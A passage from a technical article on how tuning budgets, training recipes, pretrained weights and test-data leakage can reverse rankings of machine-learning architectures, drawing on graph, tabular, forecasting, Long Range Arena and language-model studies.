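| Peptides-func, average precision (higher is better) | 0.5930 → 0.6860 | 0.6069 → 0.6765 | 0.6535 → 0.6534 |
| Peptides-struct, mean error (lower is better) | 0.3496 → 0.2460 | 0.3357 → 0.2477 | 0.2500 → 0.2509 |
| PascalVOC-SP, F1 (higher is better) | 0.1268 → 0.2078 | 0.2873 → 0.3880 | 0.3748 → 0.4440 |
| COCO-SP, F1 (higher is better) | 0.0841 → 0.1338 | 0.2641 → 0.2922 | 0.3412 → 0.3884 |

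GCN overtook GPS on both Peptides tasks. On Peptides-func, GCN had trailed by 0.06 and gained 0.09, while GPS's score did not change. GCN now leads by about six standard errors on each task, so random seed variation is unlikely to explain the result.

Most of the change came from the prediction head, the last part of the network, which turns a summary of the whole graph into an answer. The original baselines used a single linear layer for this. Tönshoff and colleagues replaced it with a two-layer head and changed nothing else. This closed almost the whole gap on Peptides-struct and a good part of it on Peptides-func. GPS hardly benefited, probably because each GPS layer already processes information about the whole graph through a small network, whereas GCN with a linear head has no such stage.

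The deeper head does change GCN's architecture, and the exact network in the 2022 table was worse. But people cited that table as evidence about neighbor-to-neighbor networks in general, and a GCN with one extra layer in its head still passes information between neighbors. A fair criticism is that the final scores mix several changes. Tönshoff and colleagues also gave the baselines GPS's learning-rate schedule and repaired the shortcut connections in GCN, so only the head experiment isolates a single cause.

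GPS kept its lead on both image tasks. Every network improved there, partly because Tönshoff and colleagues rescaled the input features to comparable ranges, which earlier papers had mostly neglected. GPS's lead over GatedGCN shrank from 0.088 to 0.056 on PascalVOC-SP and grew from 0.077 to 0.096 on COCO-SP. (The fifth dataset has a separate problem with its link-prediction metric.)

Retuning only the neglected baseline can also mislead. On PascalVOC-SP, the retuned GatedGCN scores 0.3880, above the 0.3748 that GPS scored in its own paper. Comparing those two results would suggest that the ranking had reversed, but the reversal disappears once GPS is retuned too.

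### Tabular models at three levels of tuning

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 datasets of ordinary tables, such as customer records and laboratory measurements. Most models ran with their default settings and with 200 random configurations. The paper's public leaderboard lists each of these models three times: with defaults, with its best configuration, and as an ensemble, a weighted mix of predictions from several of its configurations.

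The scores are Elo ratings, as in chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another has expected odds of 10 to 1 of beating it on a dataset. The scale is set so that a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with default settings scores 1,000. CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM also combine decision trees, adding them one after another to correct earlier errors. RealMLP, TabM and ModernNCA are neural networks.

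| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | **1432** | **1475** | 1489 |
| TabM | 1348 | 1455 | 1552 |
| ModernNCA | 1302 | 1404 | 1435 |
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1349 | **1569** |
| XGBoost | 1229 | 1409 | 1446 |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1450 | 1532 |

Among these six, Kendall's tau is 0.33 between the default and tuned orders and −0.07, or practically no agreement, between the default and ensembled orders. Some of the swaps mean little, since the ratings are uncertain by about 25 points either way, and TabM and LightGBM are effectively tied once tuned. RealMLP's rise is much too large to be explained by this uncertainty. CatBoost should beat it on about three-quarters of datasets with default settings, but RealMLP should win about 61 percent of the time when both are ensembled.

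RealMLP is still last of the six after tuning and reaches the top only with the ensemble. Erickson and colleagues argue that a benchmark should measure each model at its peak, and the last column does that for accuracy. But an ensemble is slower because it runs many trained networks. RealMLP's takes about 10 seconds to predict 1,000 rows, compared with half a second for the single tuned version and under a tenth of a second for a single CatBoost model. Someone who needs quick predictions has good reason to use the middle column, so each column isn't simply a stricter version of the one before it.

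*Beyond IID* (2026), from a team that includes TabArena's maintainers, extends the test to 142 datasets, including very large tables and tables where the test rows come from a later period or from unfamiliar groups. It cuts the search to 25 random configurations per model. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ratings from this larger collection, where CatBoost and RealMLP also change places. On the 98 classification datasets, CatBoost leads RealMLP by 93 points with default settings and by 12 after tuning, but RealMLP leads by 38 when both are ensembles.

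The larger collection also includes foundation models, which are networks already trained on huge numbers of tables. They take the labeled rows of a new table as input and predict the rest without further training, and *Beyond IID* runs them untuned. One of them, TabICLv2, has a rating of 1176 on the classification datasets. RealMLP rates lower with defaults (1026) and after tuning (1146), but higher as an ensemble (1206). On the regression datasets, where models predict a number, tuning alone puts RealMLP ahead. Whether TabICLv2 appears to win therefore depends on how the older models are tuned.

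In *Beyond IID*, the foundation models were competitive with tuned and ensembled models on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. They fell behind mainly on larger tables and on unfamiliar groups.

### Input length in forecasting

In forecasting, the ranking of two models can depend on a single setting, the number of past steps they receive as input. Abdelmalak and colleagues compared Crossformer, which uses attention, with TimeMixer, which mixes patterns at several time scales, on predicting the next 96 steps of a weather dataset with 21 measurements. Crossformer did better with 96 past steps, and TimeMixer did better with 336. The researchers retuned the other hyperparameters at each input length, so the reversal doesn't come from settings that suited only one length.

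A benchmark that fixes the input length will therefore produce a clear winner, but which network wins depends on which of the two lengths it uses. It is fairer to let each network use the length that suits it. When Abdelmalak and colleagues did this, Crossformer had a mean squared error of 0.153 and TimeMixer had 0.199.

That settles the order for forecasts of 96 steps, but the order across the whole dataset is less clear. Crossformer also leads at 192 and 720 steps but trails at 336, where its score comes from another paper. Its error averages 0.296 over the four lengths. TimeMixer's detailed results average 0.318, but the summary table in the same paper lists 0.246, which would put TimeMixer ahead.

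The usual input length of 96 steps also disadvantages networks that forecast each measurement from its own history alone. These did best with 96 steps in only 11 percent of cases, and mostly did best with 336 or 720. Networks that combine the measurements did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55 percent of cases. With the input length tuned, PatchTST, which treats each measurement separately, had the best average rank on seven standard datasets.

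### Equal numbers of trials

The obvious remedy is to give every architecture the same number of trials. This removes the crudest unfairness, but it isn't neutral.

The number of trials an architecture needs depends on the size of the search space. In the example with A and B, a quarter of B's settings were good and B overtook A at the fifth trial. If someone searches wider ranges, so that only a tenth of the settings are good, B needs 12 trials. With narrower ranges and half the settings good, it needs 2. An experimenter who allows ten trials each therefore partly decides the winner by choosing the ranges, even though the architectures stay the same.

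Abdelmalak and colleagues gave every model 20 tuning trials for each dataset and forecast length. Besides the shared hyperparameters, PatchTST had two of its own, with 4 possible combinations, while Crossformer had three, with 360. Twenty trials may also have been too few for simpler models. DLinear, a linear method, had an error of 0.374 when forecasting the weather 96 steps ahead but only 0.210 at 192 steps. Since the nearer future should be easier to predict, the search at 96 steps probably missed good settings.

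Trials also differ in how much computing they take. Suppose that one trial of B takes as much as ten of A. With twenty trials each, B wins by 84 to 80. With equal computing, B gets only two trials to A's twenty and loses by 76.1 to 80. In the sentiment experiment of Dodge and colleagues, a trial took 1.56 seconds for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the convolutional network, so fifty trials of logistic regression took as long as two of the network. These times understate the difference in computing, because the network ran on a graphics processor and logistic regression on an ordinary one. In TabArena, LightGBM's full search took 417 seconds per 1,000 rows, and RealMLP's took 6,565 on the same type of processor. In the time LightGBM took, RealMLP would have finished about 13 of its 201 configurations.

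Measuring the budget in hours deals with this, and the ranking can change more than once as the budget grows. Dodge and colleagues tested one sentiment classifier with three kinds of word representation. With less than 2 hours for tuning, the simplest kind did best. Between about 6 hours and a day, the best choice was ELMo, a pretrained language network, with its weights frozen. With 10 days, it was ELMo with its weights adjusted to the task. An earlier study had recommended the frozen version, which is right for the middle range. But hours depend on the hardware and on how well the code is written, so they aren't a neutral measure either.

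Neither measure includes work done before the count began. Researchers know from years of experience which hyperparameter ranges are worth searching for a familiar architecture. An automated search produced the NAS architecture by scoring thousands of candidate designs on Penn Treebank. The architecture finished close behind the LSTM on that dataset and further behind on Wikitext-2. Melis and colleagues suspected, but could not confirm, that the search had fitted the design to Penn Treebank.

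A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still support a conclusion if the architecture with less tuning wins, because giving it more would not change the order, as Dodge and colleagues point out. If the architecture with more tuning wins, the cause could be the architecture, the budget or both. On TabArena's leaderboard of October 2026, which Cheng and colleagues reprint, the untuned foundation model Kumo-Tabular leads with 1957 points. The best model trained afresh on each dataset, a tuned and ensembled RealMLP, has 1476. The gap of 481 points is nearly twice what RealMLP gains from tuning and ensembling together. However, Kumo-Tabular's developers must have made many choices during pretraining, which a count of zero tuning trials omits.

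## Training recipes and starting weights

An architecture can do badly on a benchmark because its layers cannot compute the answer, or because training didn't produce the weights that would, and a single score doesn't show which. Architectures also differ in how much their designers assumed about the data. A convolutional network computes each value from a small neighborhood, so it treats nearby items as related even before training. A transformer compares every item in a sequence with every other, through a mechanism called attention, and has to learn which of them are related.

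When training starts from random weights and labeled examples are scarce, the architecture whose built-in assumptions fit the data usually performs best. A training recipe can provide the same benefit by, for example, starting from pretrained weights or adding distorted copies of the examples. This helps architectures that lack those assumptions much more than those that already have them.

### The Transformer and S4 on Long Range Arena

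Tay and colleagues introduced Long Range Arena in 2020 to test how well networks connect distant parts of a long sequence. It has six classification tasks:

- ListOps: work out the result of nested operations, such as maximum and median, on single digits.
- Text: decide whether a film review is positive, reading it one character at a time.
- Retrieval: decide whether two research papers are linked by a citation.
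- Image: recognize the object in a small gray picture, given as a single line of 1,024 pixels.
- Pathfinder and PathX: decide whether a dashed path connects two points, in pictures of 1,024 and 16,384 pixels.

The original Transformer averaged 53.7 percent, with PathX counted at 50 percent because the network did no better than guessing on it. In 2022, S4 reached 86.1 percent. S4 is a state-space model, an architecture that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. Its designers chose starting weights that make old information fade slowly. The result led researchers to develop a line of similar architectures.

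Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected that the comparison mostly measured these built-in assumptions. They added a stage called self-pretraining, using only the task's own training sequences, without their labels. They hid part of each sequence (half the pixels in a picture, 15 percent of the characters in a text, 10 percent of the symbols in ListOps) and trained the network to fill in the missing part. Starting from those weights, they then trained it on the labels as usual.

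Self-pretraining raised the Transformer's average from 53.7 to 81.3 with the original model size and nearly all of the original settings. For the comparison with S4, Amos and colleagues used larger Transformers with rotary embeddings, which encode how far apart two items are. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Transformer, random start | S4, no pretraining | Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, self-pretrained |
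|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 47.90 | **59.60** | **61.49** | 61.25 |
| Text | 79.08 | **86.82** | **91.02** | 90.34 |
| Retrieval | 82.31 | **90.90** | **91.57** | 88.74 |
| Image | 75.04 | **88.65** | 86.04 | **89.36** |
| Pathfinder | 76.64 | **94.20** | 94.16 | **94.92** |
| PathX | 84.72 | **96.35** | 92.98 | **96.94** |
| Published average | 74.28 | **86.09** | 86.21 | **86.75** |

Without pretraining, S4 leads the Transformer on all six tasks, by 11.8 points on average. With both networks pretrained, the Transformer leads on three of the six, but S4 keeps the higher average by about half a point. (S4's six scores average 86.9, slightly above the published average, which would make its lead 0.7.) Pretraining raised the Transformer's average by 11.3 points more than S4's, and the average ranking would have flipped only if that difference had exceeded 11.8.

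The overall order therefore didn't reverse. It appears to reverse only if someone compares the pretrained Transformer (86.21) with the S4 that wasn't pretrained (86.09), which is the same mistake as retuning one network and reusing the other's old score.

Some of the reversals on single tasks are also weak. The Transformer leads on ListOps by 0.24 points. When Amos and colleagues retrained S4 without pretraining for another experiment, its scores differed from the published ones by 0.7 points on Text and 0.8 on Image, so gaps of this size are unreliable. The Transformer's 2.8-point lead on Retrieval comes mostly from pretraining having lowered S4's score there. Against S4's better score of 90.90, the lead is 0.7 points.

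The size of the Transformer's improvement also depends on the baseline. In a 2025 abstract of the work, Amos and colleagues compare a score of 53.6 for the Transformer trained from scratch with 86.2 for the pretrained one. The larger network and rotary embeddings account for 20.6 points of that difference, before any pretraining. These gains overlap, since pretraining added 27.7 points to the original network but only 11.9 to the improved one.

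### Whether the extra training explains the gain

Self-pretraining requires extra computation, so a fair check has to hold total computation fixed. Amos and colleagues allowed 30 passes through the data for Text and 150 for Image, and varied how many of these went to pretraining.

| Share of passes spent on pretraining | Text: Transformer | Text: S4 | Image: Transformer | Image: S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
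| None | 79.08 | **87.51** | 75.04 | **87.83** |
| 20% | **90.20** | 89.50 | 84.45 | **87.15** |
| 40% | **90.56** | 89.10 | 84.95 | **87.72** |
| 60% | **90.65** | 88.87 | 84.32 | **87.63** |

On Text, the ranking flips once a fifth of the passes go to pretraining. On Image, the Transformer gains more than 9 points but still trails. Longer training therefore can't explain the improvement, at least on these two tasks. However, the check measures training in passes rather than hours, and a pass may take longer for one architecture than for the other.

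Pretraining on unrelated data helped less than self-pretraining. Pythia-70M, a small language model already trained on a large collection of text, averaged 71.6 percent on the five tasks it could run. The same network averaged 62.8 percent when it started from random weights, and the self-pretrained Transformer averaged 84.9 percent. Pythia's input also changed from word fragments to single characters and pixels, which probably lowered its score.

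The training recipe that nearly closed the gap between S4 and the Transformer on Long Range Arena narrowed it by very different amounts on other tasks. On a color version of the Image task, S4's lead fell from 11.7 points to 1.4. On recognizing spoken commands from raw sound, it fell from 9.2 to 5.0 when the networks processed the recording in both directions, but barely changed, from 9.1 to 9.0, when they processed it forwards only.

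### How much of S4's lead came from its starting weights

S4 had an advantage even before any pretraining because its designers had derived good starting weights mathematically. Amos and colleagues instead gave random starting weights to both S4 and DLR, a much simpler relative. They ran both models on four of the tasks (ListOps, Text, Image and PathX) and reported these averages.

| Network | Starting weights | No pretraining | Self-pretrained |
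|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | designed | 82.85 | 84.47 |
| S4 | random | 74.33 | 82.75 |
| DLR | designed | 77.33 | 83.37 |
| DLR | random | 55.00 | 80.47 |

Without pretraining, the designed weights raise S4's score by 8.5 points and DLR's by 22. With pretraining, the gains shrink to less than 2 points for S4 and about 3 for DLR, because the networks learn from the data most of what the designers had put in by hand.

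The Transformer's scores on the same four tasks average 71.7 without pretraining and 82.9 with it. S4's lead of 11 points shrinks to under 3 when S4 also starts from random weights, and the two networks nearly tie when both are self-pretrained as well. Whether S4 really leads depends partly on whether its starting weights count as part of the architecture. Strictly, they belong to the training recipe. But anyone who uses S4 gets them without extra work, so a comparison that removes them helps explain the lead but is little help in choosing a network.

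The weights that S4 learned in pretraining also differed from the designed ones. On Text, they concentrated on nearby characters. On PathX, they peaked every 128 steps, the width of the image, so they reflected which pixels sit above one another.

### What Long Range Arena tests

S4 learned to rely on nearby characters, so the benchmark may not need long-range connections. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, using convolutional networks with a limited range. In a four-layer network with a 7-character window, information can travel at most 12 characters in either direction before the network combines everything into one answer. This network scored 90.6 percent on Text and 90.5 on Retrieval, compared with 90.4 and 91.3 for MEGA, the record holder at the time, which combines attention with a moving average.

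Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that most of the performance on the benchmark comes from short-range patterns. Their evidence is strong on the two text tasks and weaker on the others. With a window of 61, which lets information travel 180 steps, their network reached 84 percent on Image, compared with MEGA's 90, and only 72 on Pathfinder, compared with 96. With windows up to 31, it did no better than guessing on Pathfinder. On ListOps, it never exceeded 53 percent with any window, compared with MEGA's 63. However, some of the distance in Pathfinder is artificial, because flattening the image into a sequence puts vertically adjacent pixels 32 steps apart.

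They also brought the Transformer close to the best results without a separate pretraining stage. For the image tasks and ListOps, they trained on altered copies of the examples. For the text tasks, they trained the network to fill in hidden characters while it learned to classify. Rotary embeddings were essential to this. Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *Viewing Transformers Through the Lens of Long Convolutions Layers*, instead built the missing assumption into the architecture, narrowing the Transformer's gap by making attention smoother and more local.

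People still rank new designs on Long Range Arena. *WaveSSM* (2026) reports beating S4 on four of the six tasks, but two of those are Text and Retrieval, where a lead is weak evidence of long-range ability. In *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* (2025), a few changes to Mamba, a state-space model, gave strong results on the benchmark without hurting its performance on language tasks. Benchmark scores can evidently rise a good deal without a matching change in language performance.

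### Architecture search and the recipe around it

In automated architecture search, the candidate designs are often so similar that the recipe matters more than the choice among them. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they used the same recipe to train eight designs found by the search and eight drawn at random from the same candidates. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the designs from the search did worse on average than the random ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the largest improvement over random designs was 0.69 percentage points.

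They then took eight random designs from one widely used set of candidates and trained them under ten protocols. These ranged from a plain protocol to one with every popular addition, such as covering part of each training image and training for 1,500 passes instead of 600. Accuracy differed by more than 3 points between the plainest and the fullest protocol. For comparison, 214 random designs trained under one fixed protocol all scored between 96.2 and 97.6 percent. One of the additions widens the network, which changes the architecture, so not quite all of the 3-point difference comes from the training recipe.

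This experiment shows that the recipe can raise the scores of all designs together, but not whether it changes their order, because Yang and colleagues report the average, spread and best score under each protocol but not the rankings. The risk of a misleading ranking is therefore greatest in tables that mix results from different recipes. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results both with and without the additions.

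A shared recipe can also affect the order itself. NAS-Bench-201 is a public table of results for 15,625 designs, all trained with the same learning rate and the same method for setting the starting weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-Aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, argue that no single learning rate can suit so many different structures. In a deep network, an adjustment to an early layer changes the input of every later layer, so the effects build up, and a step that is safe in a shallow network may be too large. They looked for the largest learning rate at which the first training step doesn't change any layer's values too much, and derived the rule

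η = *c* / (*q* √(Σ *L*³))

Here η is the learning rate, *q* is the width of the convolution window, and *L* is the number of activation steps along one path from input to output. The sum runs over all such paths. The constant *c* comes from tuning one small network. A chain with four steps needs an eighth of the learning rate of a chain with one, since √64 is 8. Adding a second path of the same length lowers the rate to about an eleventh of the one-step rate, and widening the window from 1 to 3 divides it by 3. A companion rule makes a layer's starting weights smaller when more layers feed into it.

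The predicted learning rates correlated well with the largest workable rates Chen and colleagues found by trial (0.84 for simple networks and 0.86 for convolutional ones). They then retrained a random sample of designs from NAS-Bench-201 with these settings, leaving the rest of the recipe unchanged. Average accuracy rose by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, 1.2 on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The ranking changed, most among the top designs, and the gaps between designs shrank.

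Rankings at the top would also change somewhat by chance. When Yang and colleagues retrained 32 designs from their own set of candidates, changing only the seed, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means about a quarter of the pairs switched order. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which helps, but they don't separate reordering due to better learning rates from reordering that new seeds alone would have caused. The higher average accuracy is better evidence that the shared recipe had held many designs back.

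### Small image networks with and without pretrained weights

Changing the starting weights can also leave the ranking unchanged. In *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?*, Shahriar (2026) compared nine small image classifiers under one recipe and trained two of them, MobileNetV3-Small (2019) and MobileNetV4-Conv-S (2024), from both public ImageNet weights and random weights. Shahriar's earlier *Comparative Analysis of Lightweight CNNs for Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) did the same for MobileNetV3-Small and the larger EfficientNet-B0. The table shows the leads in percentage points.

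| Dataset | EfficientNet-B0 over MobileNetV3, pretrained | Same pair, random start | MobileNetV3 over MobileNetV4, pretrained | Same pair, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.23 | 3.88 | 0.16 | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.70 | 10.93 | 0.53 | 1.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.13 | 9.68 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

The order is the same in every row, but random weights widen the gap in five of the six comparisons. This agrees with the finding on Long Range Arena that training from scratch exaggerates the differences between architectures. With pretrained weights, MobileNetV3's two smallest leads over MobileNetV4 are within the uncertainty from the test images. Shahriar trained each network once per setting, so nobody knows how much the other leads would change with a new seed.

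Pretrained weights can affect accuracy more than architecture does when only one of the networks being compared has them. Trained from random weights, EfficientNet-B0 scored below SqueezeNet1.1, the weakest of the nine pretrained networks, on all three datasets. A schedule of 100 epochs instead of 20 raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy by 2 to 5 points, but it still trailed its pretrained version by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10, 10.1 on CIFAR-100 and 17.5 on Tiny ImageNet. The Tiny ImageNet gap probably overstates the benefit of pretraining, because that dataset is derived from the one used for pretraining.

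Even using the same recipe for the final training doesn't remove differences in the networks' earlier training. RepViT-M1.0, a 2024 network, led the nine on Tiny ImageNet by 1.1 points. Its public weights came from distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, while most of the others' weights did not. As Shahriar notes, the comparison is between combinations of architecture and weights. Someone choosing a network to download needs that comparison, but it can't establish that RepViT's architecture is better.

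### Giving every language model the same preparation

Pretrained language models differ even more in what they have already seen. Some developers train on a lot of material that resembles the benchmark tasks, and their models will do better at those tasks without being better in general. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same preparation before testing it. They used 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion weights, and 24 benchmarks that come with training examples. For each benchmark, they trained every model for five passes on those examples, tried three learning rates, and tested the version that did best on validation data.

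For the models as published, Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.52. After the common training it averaged 0.76, so the share of model pairs whose order differed between two benchmarks fell from about 24 percent to 12. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Among the mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The extra training might have created this agreement instead of revealing it. To check, Zhang and colleagues tested the models before that training, measuring how well each predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have seen during development. For models that had not been tuned to follow instructions, the resulting ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (average tau 0.78), which suggests the common training brought out a difference that already existed. For instruction-tuned models, the average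 tau was only 0.51.

The wide range of model sizes, from 70 million to 14 billion weights, may have raised the agreement somewhat, since large models tend to beat small ones at everything. Zhang and colleagues may also have raised it by dropping six benchmarks that gave odd results during training, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve. Neither seems likely to explain a change from 0.52 to 0.76, since the range of sizes was the same before and after.

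The study ranks whole pretrained models, which differ in training data, size and many other ways, and all six families are built on the transformer. It therefore doesn't establish which architecture is better, but it shows that unequal preparation can reorder a ranking. This is a reason to be cautious when two architectures are compared using finished models from different developers. The ranking after common training is useful for choosing a model to train further, while the original ranking is useful for choosing one to use as is.

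### One shared recipe or one for each architecture

Many papers train every network with the same recipe because it seems fairest. *LUNA* (2025) describes a more efficient replacement for attention. Its experiments on Long Range Arena keep the benchmark's official learning-rate schedule, batch sizes and other settings, and change only the attention component. With this design, any difference in scores must come from the new component or from how well it suits the recipe. Other teams can also repeat the experiment, and nobody can favor their own network by giving it a larger tuning budget.

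The objection to a shared recipe is that it was developed with a particular architecture. Chen and colleagues warn that a benchmark can favor designs for which the standard settings "happen to work out well". The recipe can even determine which model wins, since ResNet-50 and DeiT-S each beat the other when both use the recipe developed for the winner. A shared recipe may also suit an architecture at one size and fail at another, as when some Transformer variants became unstable at 3 billion parameters.

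Models can score much higher on Long Range Arena than they do under its official settings. In the original results, the Transformer and seven more efficient variants averaged between 46.7 and 54.2 percent, a range of 7.5 points. Self-pretraining raised the plain Transformer's average by nearly 28 points. Amos and colleagues didn't pretrain the seven variants at that size, so we don't know whether their ranking would hold.

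Adapting the recipe to each architecture brings back the problem of unequal tuning, but fixing the procedure for adapting it in advance helps. Chen and colleagues' rule uses a formula, and Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea on a small scale by letting each model use the best of three learning rates. Self-pretraining is another such procedure, since every network goes through the same steps but learns its own starting weights. It could also be optional. If S4 could skip pretraining on Retrieval, where pretraining hurt its performance, its average lead over the pretrained Transformer would grow to 1.1 points.

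When a study can use only one recipe for all models, a win is more convincing if the recipe was developed for the loser, just as it is when the loser had more tuning. A model that loses under a recipe developed for the winner may only need different settings. Shahriar therefore claims only that MobileNetV4-Conv-S failed to improve on its predecessor under the recipes tested, and leaves open how it would do with training designed for it.

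## Information that leaks from the test data

A comparison is unfair if one model can use the test answers, even when the models are tuned equally and trained with suitable recipes. Leakage is information that reaches a model during training or testing but would not be available in real use. It raises a model's score only if the model receives the leaked information as input and can use it to make better predictions. Models differ in both respects, so removing a leak often lowers one model's score much more than another's, which can flip their ranking.

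Information can leak when the training and test data contain copies of the same record, or different records of the same person or web page. It can also leak when a model receives information from after the moment of prediction, or when preprocessing uses the test labels. Leakage is common in published research. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) cites a running survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that had catalogued 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

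### One leak, unequal gains

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran each model twice on the same split, once with a leak and once without. The experiment used eight datasets and three simple models, including logistic regression and a random forest. Sharma reports results in percentage points of AUC, the probability that a model rates a random positive case above a random negative one.

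When Sharma copied a fifth of the test rows into the training data, the random forest gained 2.55 points and logistic regression only 0.65. A forest can isolate very small regions of the data and so, in effect, store individual rows. Logistic regression fits only one weight per column, so it can't store much.

A second leak had the opposite effect. Sharma added columns of random numbers to each dataset and kept up to 25 columns that best matched the labels, including the test labels. Some of the random columns matched the test labels by luck, which raised logistic regression's score by about 2.5 points and the forest's by 0.74, perhaps because a forest already ignores many useless columns.

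The average gains from copied rows would make a forest appear better than logistic regression even if it were up to 1.9 points worse. The leaked column selection could instead favor logistic regression, offsetting a deficit of about 1.8 points. The direction of the bias therefore depends on both the leak and the models.

The largest leak, which raised scores by an average of 2.42 points, came from replacing each category in a column with the average label of its rows, including test rows. It was also the leak least likely to change the models' order. The three models' gains were all between 2.09 and 2.60 points, so it could reverse only a gap of about half a point. The leak is larger when fewer rows share a category, because each test row's own label then makes up more of the average it receives as input. For logistic regression, the gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and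 0.61 with fifty.

Leaks that don't involve labels mattered much less. Using the test rows to rescale the columns or fill in missing values changed the average score by about 0.1 points or less. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* found a similar range of effects across 2,047 datasets, from under 0.5 points of AUC for the mildest kind of leak to over 7 points for memorized rows in extreme settings.

### Duplicated articles in two graph datasets

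Squirrel and chameleon are two datasets of Wikipedia articles and the links between them. Neural networks use an article's links and some of its nouns to predict which of five traffic levels it belongs to. Researchers have often used both to test networks designed for graphs in which linked items tend to belong to different classes.

Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, found many groups of articles with exactly the same monthly traffic and links. These duplicates make up 57 percent of squirrel and 61 percent of chameleon, where one group had 92 members. Some members of a group appear in the training data and others in the test data. Because duplicates share a label, a network can predict a test article's label by finding a training article with the same links. GraphSAGE, a standard graph network, scored 74.9 percent on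 the duplicates in chameleon and 46.2 percent on the other articles.

Platonov and colleagues then removed the duplicates and retested 17 networks. The table gives accuracy in percent and rank for five of them, all specialized designs except GCN.

| Network | Squirrel, before → after | Rank | Chameleon, before → after | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 68.9 → 35.9 | 1 → 10 | 77.9 → 40.6 | 1 → 4 |
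| GloGNN | 61.2 → 35.1 | 3 → 14 | 70.0 → 25.9 | 3 → 17 |
| JacobiConv | 46.2 → 29.7 | 5 → 17 | 68.3 → 39.0 | 4 → 10 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 → 41.1 | 4 → 1 | 64.2 → 41.9 | 5 → 1 |
| GCN | 39.1 → 39.5 | 6 → 2 | 50.2 → 40.9 | 10 → 3 |

On squirrel, FSGNN led GCN by almost 30 points before duplicate articles were removed and trailed it by 3.6 afterward. GCN's score did not drop, probably because GCN averages over an article's neighbors, which obscures the exact list of links that identifies a duplicate.

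In the same experiment, a simpler network that ignored the links scored 33.9 percent on squirrel. With each article's list of links as an extra input, it scored 65.5 percent and came second. After the duplicates were removed, the two versions scored 36.6 and 38.4 percent, so the links themselves added less than 2 points.

Removing the duplicates also shrinks the training data, which could lower scores by itself. But the smaller training set can't explain much of the change on squirrel, where GCN and several other networks scored slightly higher after the duplicates were removed.

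Kendall's tau between the old and new ranks is 0.16 on squirrel and 0.15 on chameleon, so over 40 percent of the pairs of networks changed order. Some of these changes are noise, because the filtered scores have standard deviations of about 1 to 3 points on squirrel and 2 to 5 on chameleon, and many of the networks are closer together than that. The collapse of the old leaders is well established, but the new order in the middle of the table is uncertain.

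Researchers still use the uncorrected datasets. *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) describes the duplicates and reports results on the filtered versions in an appendix, but its main table uses the originals because they are standard.

### Repeated purchases that hid a real lead

Leakage can also make two models look equal when one is better. In *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, Gupta (2026) used data from two US states to test models that read a short description of a purchase and assign it one of thousands of product codes. Organizations buy the same things repeatedly, so a random split put about 61 percent of the test descriptions in the training data as well.

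The two strongest models on Washington State's marketplace purchases were a nearest-neighbor lookup, which copies the code of the most similar training description, and DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Gupta compared them on a random split and three stricter splits. The table gives accuracy in percent, with leads calculated from unrounded scores.

| Test data | Descriptions also in training | Nearest neighbor | Transformer | Lead |
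|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rows | 61% | 87.5 | 87.1 | Nearest neighbor, 0.3 |
| Only new descriptions | 0% | 79.5 | 83.0 | Transformer, 3.6 |
| Later purchases | 27% | 81.3 | 84.9 | Transformer, 3.5 |
| New suppliers | 42% | 83.5 | 85.8 | Transformer, 2.3 |

The difference on the random split is within sampling error, so a reader would reasonably conclude that the cheap lookup was as good as the transformer. Gupta's breakdown of that split shows why. On repeated descriptions, the lookup led by 95.9 to 92.5 percent. On new ones, the transformer led by 78.5 to 73.9. If a share *s* of the test descriptions are repeats, the lookup's lead in points is

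3.4*s* − 4.6(1 − *s*)

This is zero when *s* is 57.5 percent. The random split happened to be just above that, so the two differences almost cancelled out.

Repeats are sometimes legitimate, because a company's software will see many items the company has bought before and can reuse their codes. The later-purchases split is the fairest test for such a company because it contains only the repeats that occurred. A company with a much higher share of repeats might still be better off with the lookup.

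On California's purchase orders, naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, stayed first on all four splits. The transformer's lead over the lookup grew from 0.7 points on random rows to 5.9 on new descriptions. Gupta trained each transformer once, so the effect of the random seed is unknown, but leads of 2 to 6 points are far larger than the error from sampling test items. Gupta founded a company that sells spend classification software, but this comparison uses only public data.

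### The same person, post or question on both sides

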